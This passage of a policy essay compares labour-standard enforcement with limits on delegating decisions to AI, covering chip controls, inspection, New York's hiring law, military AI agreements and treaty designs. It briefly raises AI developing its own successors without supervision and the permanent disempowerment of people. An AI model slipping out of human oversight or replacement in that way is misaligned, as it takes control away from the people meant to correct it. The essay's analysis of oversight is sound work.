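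History supports the argument from slow adoption. Ports took decades to convert to containers because they needed new cranes, ships and agreements with dockers. But software needs much less construction, and AI companies' revenue growth suggests that customers are not waiting decades. Slow adoption is more likely to protect hospitals and ministries than software companies.

Citizens may also want people to make certain decisions, whatever other countries do. The EU requires a person to decide whether to close a platform worker's account, and it did not wait for the United States or China to adopt the same rule. Grey and Segerie themselves note that drug companies compete fiercely but rarely skimp on safety. Regulators must approve a drug before anyone can sell it, courts can award damages, and patients prefer medicines that have proved safe. AI mostly lacks such safeguards, they note. Governments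 could introduce many of them without a treaty.

The pessimistic claim is therefore wrong about most delegation, but it is hard to dismiss for weapons and AI research. Even there, a cheat would have to build up a large lead before its rivals noticed and responded. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond with sabotage, from cyberattacks on a project to strikes on its data centres. In the game, sabotage is a penalty that could well exceed 5, since it may destroy the whole gain. It could also start a war, and a government might attack a project that broke no agreement. Governments would not bomb a data centre over more routine delegation, such as a foreign ministry letting software decide visa applications.

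### What could take the place of a port

Port inspectors can detain a ship, and customs officers could turn back white phosphorus matches. An agreement on AI would need a similar point at which one country can penalize another's companies.

Advanced chips are the closest thing to a physical cargo. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to uranium and propose that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that report their location. A country's supply of chips limits how many AI systems it can run, so withholding them could be a heavy penalty. But the same chip can be used to search for new medicines or to dismiss workers, and its location does not reveal which. Chip controls also cannot penalise the countries that control the supply, and a supplier that already withholds chips from a country it regards as a rival cannot use them as a further threat. Hendrycks and colleagues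 mainly want these controls to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, which is easier than using them against a great power.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could cut off customers that break a limit. The effect would depend on what else those customers could use. A company with its own machines could switch to an open-weight model and, on Raschka's figures, lose about three months of progress, though it might save money. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on one index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla, which favours open models, also notes that the US government had debated banning them and decided against it. A ban would not have removed the models that people had already downloaded.

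Licences work best in sectors sheltered from foreign competition. Governments already license doctors, banks and airlines, and could require licence holders to have a qualified person make certain decisions. A hospital that ignored the rule would risk being closed, and would lose far more from closure than it had saved on salaries. Licensing lets country A enforce its own limit but puts no pressure on country B.

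A country could put pressure on foreign companies by restricting access to its customers, as the import ban did with match factories. Suppose an insurer in B saves $2 million a year by letting software reject claims with no person involved, and earns $5 million a year from customers in A. If A bars insurers that do this, the insurer would lose more than it saves by continuing, so it will comply even though the software runs in B.

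The insurer can comply cheaply, however, by keeping human reviewers only for country A's customers and letting software decide all other claims. The reviewers would cost $200,000 a year if A's customers make a tenth of the claims. A match factory, by contrast, had to run two production processes to sell both kinds of match. A's rule therefore protects its own residents without changing much in B. If a group of countries with half of the insurer's customers adopted the rule, the cost would rise to $1 million, and at some point the insurer may find it simpler to use one procedure for everyone.

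The penalty must also depend on what each company does. In an earlier version of their paper, Chau and Kanbur found that protectionism in rich countries undermines standards in poorer ones. A general tariff on B's services would penalise insurers that kept their reviewers as much as those that dismissed them.

Closing a market to those who break limits on AI delegation has the least effect where violations would matter most, because those uses of AI need not involve selling anything. An army does not sell its targeting decisions abroad, and an AI company can use its best system for its own research without offering it to customers.

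## Checking compliance: labour inspection and AI use inside firms

To bar insurers that let software reject claims, Country A must be able to tell which insurers do so. Labour inspectors have long had a similar problem with employers. They can see an unguarded machine, but they depend on records and on workers who are willing to talk to check working hours or union rights. Establishing whether a person or a program made a decision is harder still. New York City has regulated hiring software since 2023. Its enforcement agency checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible ones.

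### What an inspector can see

A chemist can detect white phosphorus in a match without visiting the factory. An inspector has to visit to find a machine without a guard, but once there she can see that it is missing. She has good reason to arrive unannounced, because the employer might fit the guard for her visit and remove it afterwards.

An inspector can also see a child at a loom, but a girl of 13 may say she is 15, and without a birth certificate the inspector may not be able to disprove it. Other children may leave by the back door while the inspector waits at the front.

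An inspector cannot tell from a single visit how long people work. If she finds 200 weavers at their looms at three in the afternoon, they might go home at five or at nine. She also needs time sheets, which the employer keeps, and accounts from workers, who may be afraid to talk. She can check the time sheets against other records. If a mill reports a 48-hour week but its electricity meter shows that the looms run for 60 hours, she has reason to ask the employer to explain the difference.

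Freedom to organise is probably the hardest standard to check. A factory may have no union because its workers don't want one or because they are frightened, and the factory looks the same either way. An employer who dismisses an organiser will usually give another reason, such as lateness, so the inspector has to work out the motive. Checking delegation to AI is more like checking working hours or union rights than spotting a missing machine guard, because there is little to see and the employer keeps most of the records.

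### Convention No. 81 and the shortage of inspectors

The ILO's *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* (1947) requires states to maintain a system of labour inspection. Inspectors must be public officials with secure jobs and no financial interest in the firms they visit. They may enter workplaces freely, examine them and question people, as the ILO's *Strategies and practice for labour inspection* (2006) summarises. They must keep the source of a complaint secret and must not tell the employer that a complaint led to the visit. By May 2016, 145 states, not including the United States or China, had ratified the Convention.

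The Convention calls for a "sufficient" number of inspectors without giving a figure. The ILO has used benchmarks ranging from one inspector per 10,000 workers in industrial economies to one per 40,000 in the least developed countries. *OSH inspector ratio to strengthen decent workplace safety and health* (Kathayat, Mohd Tohir et al., 2026) compared these benchmarks with ILO data and found that 23 of 45 high-income countries and territories fell short. Finland had about 1.3 inspectors per 10,000 workers, while the United States had 0.07, tied with Myanmar for the lowest on the list. Some of the data are more than ten years old, and the ILO's tables do not always agree with each other.

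Other American figures vary widely, probably because some include state inspectors and others count only federal ones. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026) gives one inspector per 84,000 workers, after the federal safety agency lost more than 180 inspectors in a year. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, puts the figure at one per 200,000 workers, enough to inspect each workplace once every 191 years, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. If an employer saves $10,000 a year by breaking a rule and expects an inspection once every 191 years, the fine would have to exceed $1.9 million to deter him. Inspection is more likely at dangerous workplaces and those that attract complaints, because inspectors concentrate on them.

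### Random inspections in California

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so a fall after a visit proves little. From 1996 to 2006, however, California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen.

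Injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26% relative to the comparison group, and the improvement lasted at least five years. The inspected firms were no more likely to close, and inspection had no detectable effect on jobs, pay or sales. The estimate for sales was imprecise, so the true effect could have been a loss or gain of more than 8%.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) estimated that one inspection saves employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000. Claims averaged $25,253 a year per employer, and 26% of that over five years comes to about $33,000. The rest of the estimate is much less certain because it relies on a survey in which business executives put indirect costs, such as lost production, at $2 to $5 for every dollar of direct cost.

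The US Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate, because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its random sample and had to pick the comparison firms themselves. A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), supports the result. It examined a federal programme that also allocated inspections at random, and found 9% fewer serious injuries over five years.

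These results also bear on the ILO's founding argument. The inspected Californian firms were in the same industry and region as firms that had not been inspected, which put them in much the same position as country A. If obeying safety rules had been very expensive, we would expect more of them to have closed or cut jobs.

### Bad records and private audits

Levine and his co-authors counted injuries from insurance claims because employers' own logs are often incomplete. Inspectors tell employers to keep fuller logs, so a visit can make injuries appear to rise. In the late 1980s the federal agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large factories then more than doubled, according to Levine, probably because employers began recording injuries they had previously left out.

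Many clothing brands rely on private auditors to check their suppliers. In August 2012 an auditing firm certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under an international labour and safety standard. Weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

An auditor who hopes a factory will hire him again has a reason to be lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The auditors could not choose their clients, were paid from a central fund and knew that others would repeat some of their measurements. They became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants polluted less.

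### A dismissal that a manager signs

Suppose a country's law requires a person to decide every dismissal, and a warehouse company uses software to score its workers and propose 1,000 dismissals a month. Martin, a personnel manager, opens each file. In 990 cases, he clicks "approve" and signs the letter.

His approval rate alone does not prove that he approves proposals without reviewing them. If the software proposes only people who have missed ten shifts without explanation, a careful manager might also approve 99%. But according to the company's logs, Martin spends 40 seconds on each file, or about 11 hours a month. Checking the attendance record, asking the supervisor and reading the worker's explanation would take about 20 minutes per file, or 333 hours a month, which is enough work for two full-time people.

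| Evidence | Sign of delegation | How a company could fake it | How an inspector could misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Proposals become decisions unchanged | Alter or invent entries | They record clicks, not thought |
| Override rate | Managers reject almost nothing | Add weak cases for managers to reject | The proposals may be good |
| Time per decision | A few seconds | Leave files open for longer | The manager may have studied the case elsewhere |
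| Staffing | Too few people to read the files | List people as reviewers who do other work | Simple cases need little time |
| Purchases | The company buys software and cuts reviewers | Run an open-weight model on its own machines | Owning a tool does not show how managers use it |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report orders to approve everything | Threaten staff or pay them to keep quiet | Someone with a grudge may exaggerate |

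Staffing is probably the hardest of these to fake, because the company would have to pay two reviewers and would save little by keeping them from doing the job. Whistleblowers may be less useful here than in other labour cases, because a dismissed warehouse worker does not know who or what decided his case, whereas a seafarer knows when he has not been paid. As a company delegates more to AI, it also has fewer employees who could tell an inspector about it.

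An inspector with access to the system could also test Martin directly. She could add 50 files with obvious mistakes, such as one where the software marked a worker absent when he was on approved leave. If Martin rejects one file in a hundred without reading them, he will most likely miss all 50. A manager who reads them might catch 40. The test works only if the company can't tell which files she planted.

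Even a manager who reads every file may rely heavily on the software. He sees its score before he starts reading, and he may have to explain to his superiors why he disagreed with it, but not why he agreed. Delegation is therefore a matter of degree, and a law that restricts it has to specify how much influence software may have.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to draw that line in Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and sex bias every year. They must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

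The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that an employer can therefore avoid the law by making sure human managers play the main part in the decision. In practice, the employer judges for itself whether they do. A company with a hiring manager like Martin could argue that the law does not apply to it.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students, acting as job seekers, checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The 373 employers for which they found no audit had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no such tool, decided the law did not cover theirs, or posted the audit where the students could not find it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Two employers using identical software could have different obligations, depending on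 how each describes its own procedures.

The published audits are probably not typical either. Nearly all reported an impact ratio above 0.8, the level below which American regulators suspect discrimination. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7. The city's law does not forbid a low ratio, but publishing one could lead to a lawsuit. The largest fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and the researchers note that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a bad result may therefore prefer to hide it and risk the fine.

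The number of audits remained small. By November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits, and audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of America's largest companies.

The New York State Comptroller then examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025, and called the system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it checked the 32 companies. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. A better hotline would have limited effect, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to call.

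The law may still have changed what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had begun to avoid the tools, although the city had not taken action against anyone. After the audit, the agency agreed to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate, which is closer to what a labour inspector does. The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

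### What inspectors lack, and how AI could help them

In his report on AI, the ILO's Gilbert Houngbo acknowledged that labour inspectorates, courts and regulators may lack the expertise or data to judge whether AI systems comply with labour law. Employers may not know either, since many buy their software from outside vendors and cannot see how it works. *Null Compliance* notes that in New York neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's system and training data. An inspector entitled to enter a warehouse might find only a screen there, because the system runs on another company's servers.

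Convention No. 81 requires governments to involve specialists in inspection, including specialists in medicine, engineering, electricity and chemistry. Software engineers would fit under the same article. But hiring them helps only if inspectors consult them, and the New York agency did not consult the experts the city already had.

Houngbo also expects AI to help inspectors decide which workplaces to visit. Johnson and colleagues estimated that the federal safety agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if it had used machine learning to choose where to inspect. Software could also compare payroll, tax and dismissal records to find companies that dismiss thousands of people but employ hardly anyone to review the dismissals.

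Finding nominal approval in this way would be harder than predicting injuries, because the safety agency can learn from thousands of recorded accidents and nobody has a comparable record of decisions that managers signed without reading. AI also makes records easier to fake. Martin's company could have a language model write a different, plausible explanation for each of its 1,000 dismissals, and an inspector who read the files would conclude that someone had considered each dismissal.

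### Limits that outsiders can check

Some rules on AI need no access to the company, because an outsider can check what its customers, applicants or workers receive.

| Rule | What an outsider can check | What requires access |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed workers get written reasons | The letter | Whether the reasons are the real ones |
| Hiring software treats men and women alike | Replies to matched applications | The cause of any difference |
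| A person makes the decision | Very little | Logs, staffing, interviews and test files |
| A company does not use AI for a certain kind of research | Often nothing | Computer use and research records |

Suppose a regulator sends an employer 500 pairs of job applications, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. If 100 of the men and 70 of the women get interviews, the employer probably treats women worse, but the regulator still does not know whether the rejections came from software or a manager. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to a system and what evidence to collect. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from the results alone, but has to go inside the company to learn how much weight managers gave the software.

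Rules on outputs are also easier to enforce across borders. Country A can test a service that a company in country B sells to A's residents. But if the rule requires a person to make the decision, A has to trust B's inspectors, because Convention No. 81 leaves each state to inspect its own workplaces and the ILO has no inspectors.

Governments can make some of this hidden conduct visible. A law could entitle every worker facing dismissal to a meeting with a named manager who has the power to stop it, instead of requiring only that a person decide. Martin's company would have to hold 1,000 meetings a month. The manager might still follow the software after listening, but he could not do it in 40 seconds, and every worker would know whether the meeting had taken place. This works for decisions about a particular person, who can complain. If a company hands its research to AI, or an army hands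 over its planning, there may be nobody outside the organisation who could notice.

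## Proposed international limits on delegating decisions to AI

Military affairs are where governments have come closest to a shared limit on delegating decisions to AI, though compliance there is hardest for outsiders to check. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, the 128 parties to a UN weapons convention could not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and agreed only to two more years of drafting. Outside the European Union, the international bodies that deal with civilian AI can study it, discuss it and collect reports, but they cannot require a government or company to keep a person in charge of a decision.

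### Reserved decisions, human review and taxes

The strictest limits reserve certain decisions for people. According to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The EU likewise requires that a person make any decision to close a platform worker's account.

A right to human review allows software to make the initial decision, which the person affected can then ask a human to review. If a bank's software alone rejects a loan application, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation normally gives the applicant "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller" (here, the bank). She can also explain her view and contest the decision. National authorities can investigate and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and the rule covers foreign companies that offer services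 to people in the EU. Convention No. 193 gives platform workers a similar right, in looser wording.

Caps and taxes address the amount of automation without specifying which decisions can be automated. In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, drafted a resolution suggesting that companies report "the extent and proportion of the contribution of robotics and AI" to their results, so that governments could tax it. Parliament dropped the idea in 2017. Caps are even rarer, though American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have a contract that bans fully automated terminals.

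A modest tax on automated decisions would limit them very little. Suppose a benefits office pays $20 for a caseworker to decide a claim and $1 for software to do it. A 20% tax raises the price of the software to $1.20, and no office would go back to caseworkers to save 20 cents. On 100,000 claims the tax brings in $20,000, enough to pay caseworkers to decide 1,000 of them. For software and caseworkers to cost the same, the tax would have to be $19 a claim. Both caps and taxes also need a definition of automation, since a spreadsheet that adds up a claimant's income does work that a clerk once did.

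### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political commitment with no inspectors or penalties, and neither country lets the other examine its command systems.

The 2024 statement's wording allows extensive use of software. It mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas in 2022 Britain, France and the United States had promised human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision. Suppose software analyses the radar data, reports 40 incoming missiles and recommends a response, and the president has ten minutes to decide. He would still make the decision, but he would base it on information that nobody has had time to check.

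Both sides probably gave up very little by making the statement, since neither had shown any wish to let software launch its missiles. In that respect it resembles the Convention on the worst forms of child labour. The statement may still be useful, because a general who suspects that a rival has automated its launch decisions might want to do the same, and even a promise that nobody can verify offers some reassurance.

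The two countries went further in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement covers far more decisions than the Lima statement, but is perhaps less strict. Bessent said humans should "always be involved" (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026), and an officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds would meet that standard. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans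 in charge of military AI*, 2026).

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. States discuss them under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which they have added protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Support for negotiating on the basis of that draft grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also considered the draft a sufficient basis for a binding treaty. The experts agreed on the elements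 in September 2026.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations on AI weapons in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, also ending in a draft protocol. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, adds that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

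At the review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, the parties did not agree even to the slower plan. They gave the experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it. The talks have not yet produced any binding obligations, so there is no compliance to monitor.

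The ILO's voting rule would have produced a different result. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. If all of them are parties to the weapons convention, they make up 77% of its members, more than the two thirds of votes cast that the ILO needs to adopt a Convention. But the United States and Russia, which are among the states whose weapons matter most, could then have declined to ratify.

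Similarly, supporters of a landmine ban left the consensus talks and adopted their own treaty in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. About 160 states still belong to it, but in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Trade researchers have struggled to find countries that lowered their standards because a competitor stayed outside a treaty, but these five gave a rival outside the treaty as their reason for leaving.

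A ban on autonomous weapons will be harder to negotiate once armies have bought them in large numbers and trained soldiers to rely on them. Activists say that armed drones have already struck targets by themselves in a few conflicts, though no army has introduced them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### What the existing AI bodies can do

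In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, both limited to civilian uses. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity, like the ILO's Committee of Experts. The panel reviews research and publishes a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It cannot inspect anyone and, unlike the ILO's experts, does not judge whether a particular government has complied with a treaty. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

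The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Participants exchange views but cannot adopt binding rules.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has gone furthest towards a treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, Canada, Japan, the United States and the EU have signed it. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. That threshold is nearly as low as the two ratifications an ILO convention usually needs. Parties must report to a joint conference within two years and set up domestic oversight bodies, but the conference cannot punish a party that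 breaks the rules.

This treaty also lets each government decide the limits. Parties must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a government that does this and finds no need has complied. The obligations apply in full to public authorities, but states can choose other measures for private companies, and national defence is exempt.

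Governments have also held AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The summits produce declarations and voluntary promises, such as the safety commitments 16 companies made in Seoul. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. Each host sets its own agenda, so no permanent staff follow up on what governments promised the year before.

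### Designs for a standing body

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) was an early proposal for an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. Its inspectors would check whether a government regulates AI to the agreed standard, and the government would supervise its own companies. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to those countries.

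The plan borrows most from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies already review how well governments supervise their industries. Among the ILO's own treaties, it most resembles the Maritime Labour Convention, because a country that stays out still faces the standard when it trades with members. But port inspectors judge each ship separately, so a ship from Vanuatu can sail if it has paid its crew and stocked its kitchen. Certification applies to a whole country. If 10 of country B's 200 AI companies break the rules and its government does nothing, all 200 lose their foreign customers. This gives the other 190 a strong reason to press for enforcement, but it also punishes companies that did nothing wrong.

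The import ban was also more plausible in 2023, when few goods depended on AI and members could have turned away a limited range of products. Now that factories, banks and software companies everywhere use AI, a strict ban would stop nearly all trade with an uncertified country. The United States and China would know that few governments would do that to them.

Later proposals vary widely in what they would limit. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, that would emphasize sharing the technology with developing countries. That September more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, possibly including a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons. No such agreement is in sight. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that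 fears human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict the training of powerful models and monitor large collections of chips. The treaty would limit how capable AI becomes but leave governments free to delegate any decision to existing models.

Reporting is the easiest of the ILO's features to copy, and the Council of Europe has done so. The threshold in the Maritime Labour Convention would be much harder to adapt. That Convention could take effect only after ratification by 30 states with a third of the world's shipping tonnage, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be a share of the world's computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about three quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters was in the United States. All other countries together would therefore fall short of a third, and the United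 States could keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. A treaty limiting how hospitals and public offices use AI could use a different measure, such as each country's share of the world economy, which no single state dominates to the same degree.

The American government has shown no interest in such a body. One of its officials told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later the heads of leading AI companies went to the Council to ask for more cooperation, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports.

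### Who would sit in the workers' seats

None of these designs follows the ILO in giving workers' organisations a vote. Governments negotiating the Council of Europe treaty moved the drafting into a group that excluded campaigners, who could comment only at the wider meetings. A body that copied tripartism would have to decide who should get the seats that workers' organisations hold at the ILO, because decisions by AI affect people as customers, patients and citizens as well as workers.

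These groups often want different things. Suppose an insurer with a million customers saves $2 million a year by replacing its claims reviewers with software, and cuts each customer's premium by $2. The software wrongly rejects 300 claims worth $5,000 each. A union delegate would speak for the reviewers who lost their jobs. A consumer organisation might welcome the lower premium or fight for the 300 people who lost a total of $1.5 million. Most customers will never make a claim and would hardly notice either way.

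The ILO has a rough test for who can speak for workers. Governments must choose workers' delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations, and other delegates can challenge the choice. Union members pay dues and elect leaders, so outsiders can judge how many people a union represents. Consumer groups claim to speak for far more people than they have as members, and people who apply for benefits seldom have any organisation.

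One option is to change who holds the seat depending on the subject, as the Maritime Labour Convention does by giving seafarers their own representatives. Unions could vote on dismissals, patients' groups on diagnosis and claimants' groups on benefits. Another is to choose ordinary people by lot, as organisers did for a global citizens' assembly on climate change in 2021. People chosen this way have no obligations to a company or party, but their role ends with the assembly, so nobody is left to file complaints when a government breaks the rules, as unions have done at the ILO for a century.

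Governments' usual claim that they already represent citizens is less convincing when the decisions being delegated are their own. A ministry that lets software decide visa applications is in the position of an employer, and the applicants, most of them foreigners, cannot vote it out. If governments kept half the votes, as they have at the ILO, the offices that delegate decisions would have a large say over the limit. The ILO has a version of this problem because governments employ millions of people, but public-sector unions can oppose them there.

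### Whether limits are wanted at all

In November 2026, several leaders of AI companies argued publicly over how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think it should in many cases. They argue that once AI can be shown to prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to a law requiring human drivers in a country with 10,000 road deaths a year. If self-driving cars would halve that number, the law would result in 5,000 avoidable deaths a year.

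Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day the Axios report appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to give up their free will, and that he would not trade self-determination for greater efficiency or safety. He distinguished letting AI govern people from letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

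The disagreement over principle is smaller than it sounds, as Castro suggests. All three companies sell systems that take over more and more work. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control without changing what they build. He also named cases in which companies might have to slow down or stop, including severe job losses and AI that develops its own successors without enough supervision. He was more specific about limits than Wang or Altman were in their remarks, although he had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI.

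Castro's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it gets harder to apply as tasks grow. Deciding one benefit claim is a task, but deciding every claim in a country for ten years, under rules that officials no longer fully understand, is close to governing. No single step between the two looks like a handover. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

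The objection that limits prevent large benefits is convincing where everyone agrees on the goal and can measure the result, as with reducing road deaths. It would be most serious in poor countries. If a rural clinic's only doctor can check 40 diagnoses a day and software could make 400, a rule that a doctor must approve each one forces the clinic to turn away nine in ten of the patients it could have diagnosed. The same rule would have little effect in a rich country with plenty of doctors, so poor countries could fairly call it protectionism, as many did with labour standards in trade agreements. The objection is much weaker for decisions such as whether to go to war or how to divide a budget, because people disagree about what a good result would be and no test can show that software decides better.

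Competition is another argument against limits, and one Amodei has used himself. Mills reports that Amodei told CBS in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. This is an argument against unilateral restraint, so a government that accepts it could still sign a treaty if it trusted the treaty to restrain its adversaries.

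Some limits would give up fewer of the benefits of delegation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation does not amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights, can replace the system and have institutions able to change the arrangement. On that reasoning, a treaty could let a health service use software for every diagnosis if it kept enough trained doctors to take over and proved it by switching the software off for one day each year. Foreign inspectors could observe the test. The doctors would keep their skills, but they would have little bargaining power over a health service that could manage without their diagnoses for the rest of the year.
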